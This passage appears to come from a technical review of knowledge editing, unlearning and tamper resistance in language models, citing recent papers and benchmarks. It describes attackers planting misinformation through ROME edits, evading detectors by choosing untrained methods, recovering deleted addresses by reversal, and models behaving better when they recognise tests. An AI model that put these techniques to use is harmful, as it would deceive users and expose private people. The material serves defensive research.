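Suppose a model still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and the developer wants it to name Friedrich Merz. Nothing has to be removed, since a useful model should remember that Scholz held the office before. If the old answer comes back, a user reads something out of date, so it hardly matters who has access to the model. The developer should check whether the new fact holds in free-form answers, reworded questions and questions about its consequences, and whether unrelated answers have stayed the same. An edit can work for a few facts, although putting the new fact in the prompt often worked better in the tests described earlier.

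Deleting a person's address is harder, because a single recovery could lead a stalker to their home, and no later fix would undo that. An invented replacement may be somebody else's address, so the edit should make the model reply "I don't know" instead. If the company offers the model only through chat, it can combine the edit with a filter that blocks the address in any reply. The filter would probably provide most of the protection, but it needs a stored copy of the address, or a scrambled version of it, which the person may not want. If the company publishes the weights, the filter no longer protects the person, because anyone can run the model without it. The edit would then have to withstand prefixes, reversal and retraining, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that it would. It would be safer to publish a model trained on data with the address removed.

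A model published without hazardous biology knowledge has to meet the highest standard, because the target is a whole field, anyone can retrain the model and nobody can withdraw it. Designers of defences often report that their models resist hostile finetuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best of these defences withstand only several hundred steps when other people test them. Filtered pretraining has lasted much longer, but even thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. The developer should therefore filter the pretraining data, then test the finished model by retraining it for as long as a serious attacker would and by putting scientific papers in the prompt, which filtering doesn't protect against. If the results are poor, the developer can still decide not to publish. Giving a small group access first would also reveal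 some problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

### How much an audit can show

Suppose the company in the address case has handled many deletion requests. An auditor picks 300 of the deleted addresses at random, tries to recover each one, and fails every time. If the true recovery rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

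(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The table applies the same formula to audits of different sizes, for a company that has deleted 10,000 addresses.

| Addresses tested, none recovered | Upper bound on the recovery rate | Addresses that could still be recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The formula requires independent trials. Asking ten questions about each of 30 addresses also makes 300 trials, but if the model tends to reveal an address either easily or not at all, there are effectively only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. A rate would also do little to reassure the person who made one of the requests, so the auditor would have to test that person's address as hard as possible.

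The bound also depends on the attack's strength, which the auditor can measure on a model that is known to hold the facts but has learned not to state them. If the attack finds 40% of the facts in that model and fails on all 300 tested in the edited model, the upper bound on the share of facts still held rises from 1% to 2.5% (1% / 0.4). This assumes that the deleted facts are as easy to find as those in the comparison model, which may be optimistic.

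A low recovery rate can still affect many people. Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J with a maximum-entropy method, and 2.4% of the old answers were still recoverable from hidden states. At that rate, about 12 of 500 deleted facts would be recoverable. The 2.4% came from a sample of 587 facts, so sampling error alone could put the number between about 7 and 20.

The 1% bound and the 2.4% rate apply only to repeating the same attack on similar facts, and a different attack may have a different recovery rate. Rewording the questions recovered 27.9% of the answers from those same GPT-J edits, equivalent to about 140 facts out of 500. Running the hidden-state attack on thousands more facts would only have measured the 2.4% more precisely. An audit report should therefore state which attacks were used, the number of guesses and the exact version of the model, and any later training makes the report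 out of date.

### What many edits cost

A company that grants every deletion request will make thousands of edits, and the damage from them accumulates. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested 1,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA finetuning. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about chance accuracy on MMLU. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, so the usual scores would not have revealed the drop.

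Anand also found damage that MMLU does not detect. The edited models answered questions about facts that no edit had targeted, and each prompt included three documents: one correct, one outdated and one misleading.

| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| LoRA with cautious settings | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
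| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

The cautious LoRA model scored the same on MMLU as before but was worse at judging which document to trust. Its confidence was also a less reliable sign that it was right, which is a problem for any system that should hold back when unsure. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no such effect. The document test was deliberately harsh because every question came with two bad documents. Anand also estimated the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect existing knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made those two methods look worse. On Mistral, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

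Part of the problem is that companies receive requests one at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared edits made singly with the same edits made in one batch on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Made singly, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits had failed by 2,000, while a single batch still worked at 10,000. Their explanation is that the changes pile up in the weights. They derive a worst-case limit on the size of the edited matrix after t edits, where a and b are constants:

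- original size + a × t, if each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in MEMIT;
- original size + b × (1 + log t), if each edit also protects the earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit;
- original size + b, if the result equals that of one batch.

After 10,000 edits, the second limit allows about ten times as much growth as the third. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running record of all previous keys, which lets them add edits one at a time and get the same weights as they would from a single batch. The match is exact only when the edits to each layer don't affect the calculations for the next. With this version of MEMIT, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of edited questions after 10,000 edits. Its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

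Locality was much worse. On CounterFact it was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, while on ZsRE it stayed near 38%. Unreliable reference answers, a known problem with ZsRE, may partly explain the low ZsRE score. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports locality both before and after editing, and even single ROME edits cut it from 56.7% to 23.4% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A model can evidently keep its general ability and still lose many individual facts.

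Other recent methods also postpone the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to repeated edits disrupting the largest components of the weights' singular value decomposition, which general abilities depend on. Protecting those components largely preserved the models' abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports results close to the unedited model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas most older methods had declined sharply by 5,000. Edits written as free text damage models much sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two earlier methods reduced Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's scores on three language tasks to near zero within 100 such edits, though the paper's own method held up for all 500.

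Repeated editing can also weaken protections that the developer wanted to keep. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that a few dozen edits could make models less safe on tests of toxicity and truthfulness, even after instruction tuning. A developer who edits for safety should rerun the safety tests with every edit in place.

### Edits that someone else has made

The same techniques let an attacker plant a falsehood in a model and then share the model. In *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that editing takes little compute, is effective and is hard to notice, and that people upload and download altered models without any verification.

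General benchmarks are unlikely to expose a malicious edit. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, used ROME to plant misinformation in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%. They conclude that malicious edits are difficult to detect. In their locality tests, however, ROME preserved only 41.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions, so someone with a record of the original answers might notice that many had changed. An attacker could avoid this with WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory and preserved all of the unrelated answers, but the shared model would then need an extra component.

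Early detectors, such as those in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), use hidden states or output probabilities to classify one fact at a time as edited or unedited, so the defender has to guess which facts to check. Mao and colleagues found that such detectors worked well on the editing methods they were trained on but poorly on others, and an attacker can choose a method the detector wasn't trained on.

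Youssef and colleagues removed the need to guess by working from the weights alone. They made 600 edits to copies of a model and put each edited matrix into the original. Instead of a question, they gave the model the same five meaningless tokens each time, and trained the rest of the edited layer until the model produced each matrix's new answer. On ROME edits it had not seen, the trained model gave the new answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on which model was used, and at least 87% of the time for kinds of fact missing from its training. These figures cover only ROME edits, and AlphaEdit leaves a fainter mark on the weights.

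A simpler check for edits needs no training. Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 of the largest pieces of a weight matrix, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-J gave 2.46 on average if the matrix contained a ROME edit and 1.37 if it didn't. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 with an edit and 1.36 without. A defender would still need to know how often an unedited model produces a count high enough to suggest an edit.

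A defender with a suspicious model can use reversal, which permanently deletes those pieces. After the deletion, Llama 3 scored about as well on six language tests as it had before. Youssef and colleagues reversed most ROME edits using only the edited weights, so Mao and colleagues' claim that changes to the weights are hard to undo without the original model seems too pessimistic for ROME edits. Removing only the harmful edits takes more information. The selective method of Jiang and colleagues starts from a detector's list of edited facts, so it can't do better than the detector.

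If the developer still offers the original weights, downloading them again is more reliable than any repair. Someone who downloads a model from which an address has been deleted can also use the reversal procedure to recover the address.

### False beliefs as a testing tool

Safety researchers sometimes also want to use an edit to make a model believe something false during a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its behaviour might be more revealing if it believed nobody was testing it.

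Researchers also use implanted beliefs to check their auditing methods. They give a model a known flaw, often with synthetic document finetuning, and see whether an auditor can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), whom Sutradhar and Roger cite, tested auditing methods on such a model.

The main practical limit is that each belief needs a new finetuning run, so an audit can try only a few. Finetuning can also change the model in ways unrelated to the belief, and then the auditor is no longer testing the model that the company will release. Sutradhar and Roger hoped to avoid the repeated finetuning with their single model that accepts any claim placed in a tag. They tried it on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave as an agent, using the tag to influence whether the model believed it was being tested.

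The tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt or rewriting the scenario. One reason Sutradhar and Roger give is that the small model they studied often acted as if it believed the ordinary prompt. They don't claim that the model believed the tag's description of its situation, because it could have behaved the same way if it were only going along with an instruction. More capable models might be harder to fool, since they have firmer knowledge and may be better at noticing a conflict with it. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool and don't propose it for models in use.

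Because of these limits, the developer learns more from a test when the model misbehaves than when it behaves well. Misbehaviour is worth investigating if the model seems to believe that nobody is watching, but a model that behaves well may be trustworthy or may have realised that the belief was false. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness without separate evidence that the model held the belief, and the available measures of belief are imperfect.

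### What developers report using

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, including how to edit a model's beliefs reliably with few side effects. They think giving a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures might complement refusal training and unlearning. Before anyone depends on this approach, they want benchmarks for precise changes to knowledge, methods that work on a larger scale, and demonstrations against specific, realistic risks.

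They also ask developers to test models after tampering. Most studies of tamper resistance test only finetuning. An attacker could also prune the model, round its weights, merge it with another model or train a second model on its outputs. A defence that stops one of these attacks may fail against another. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set of attacks, so a developer can easily choose tests that a superficial safeguard will pass.

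Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language model families to see what developers currently do. The families were released between January and October 2025 and include Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering, including unlearning | 0 of 10 |
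| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Some of the six describe choosing data for later safety training, which does less to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model than filtering the pretraining data. Only the gpt-oss family has tampering tests, and OpenAI published a separate paper on hostile finetuning of it. That paper also reports that a form of data filtering had not worked on gpt-oss, so even data filtering, the most commonly reported safeguard, needs testing on each model.

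Companies that keep their weights private mostly combine safety training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and enforced usage rules. These measures leave the knowledge in the model and are meant to control who can get it. A company can update a classifier the day someone finds a way past it, which is a considerable advantage over an edit, but only while the weights stay private.
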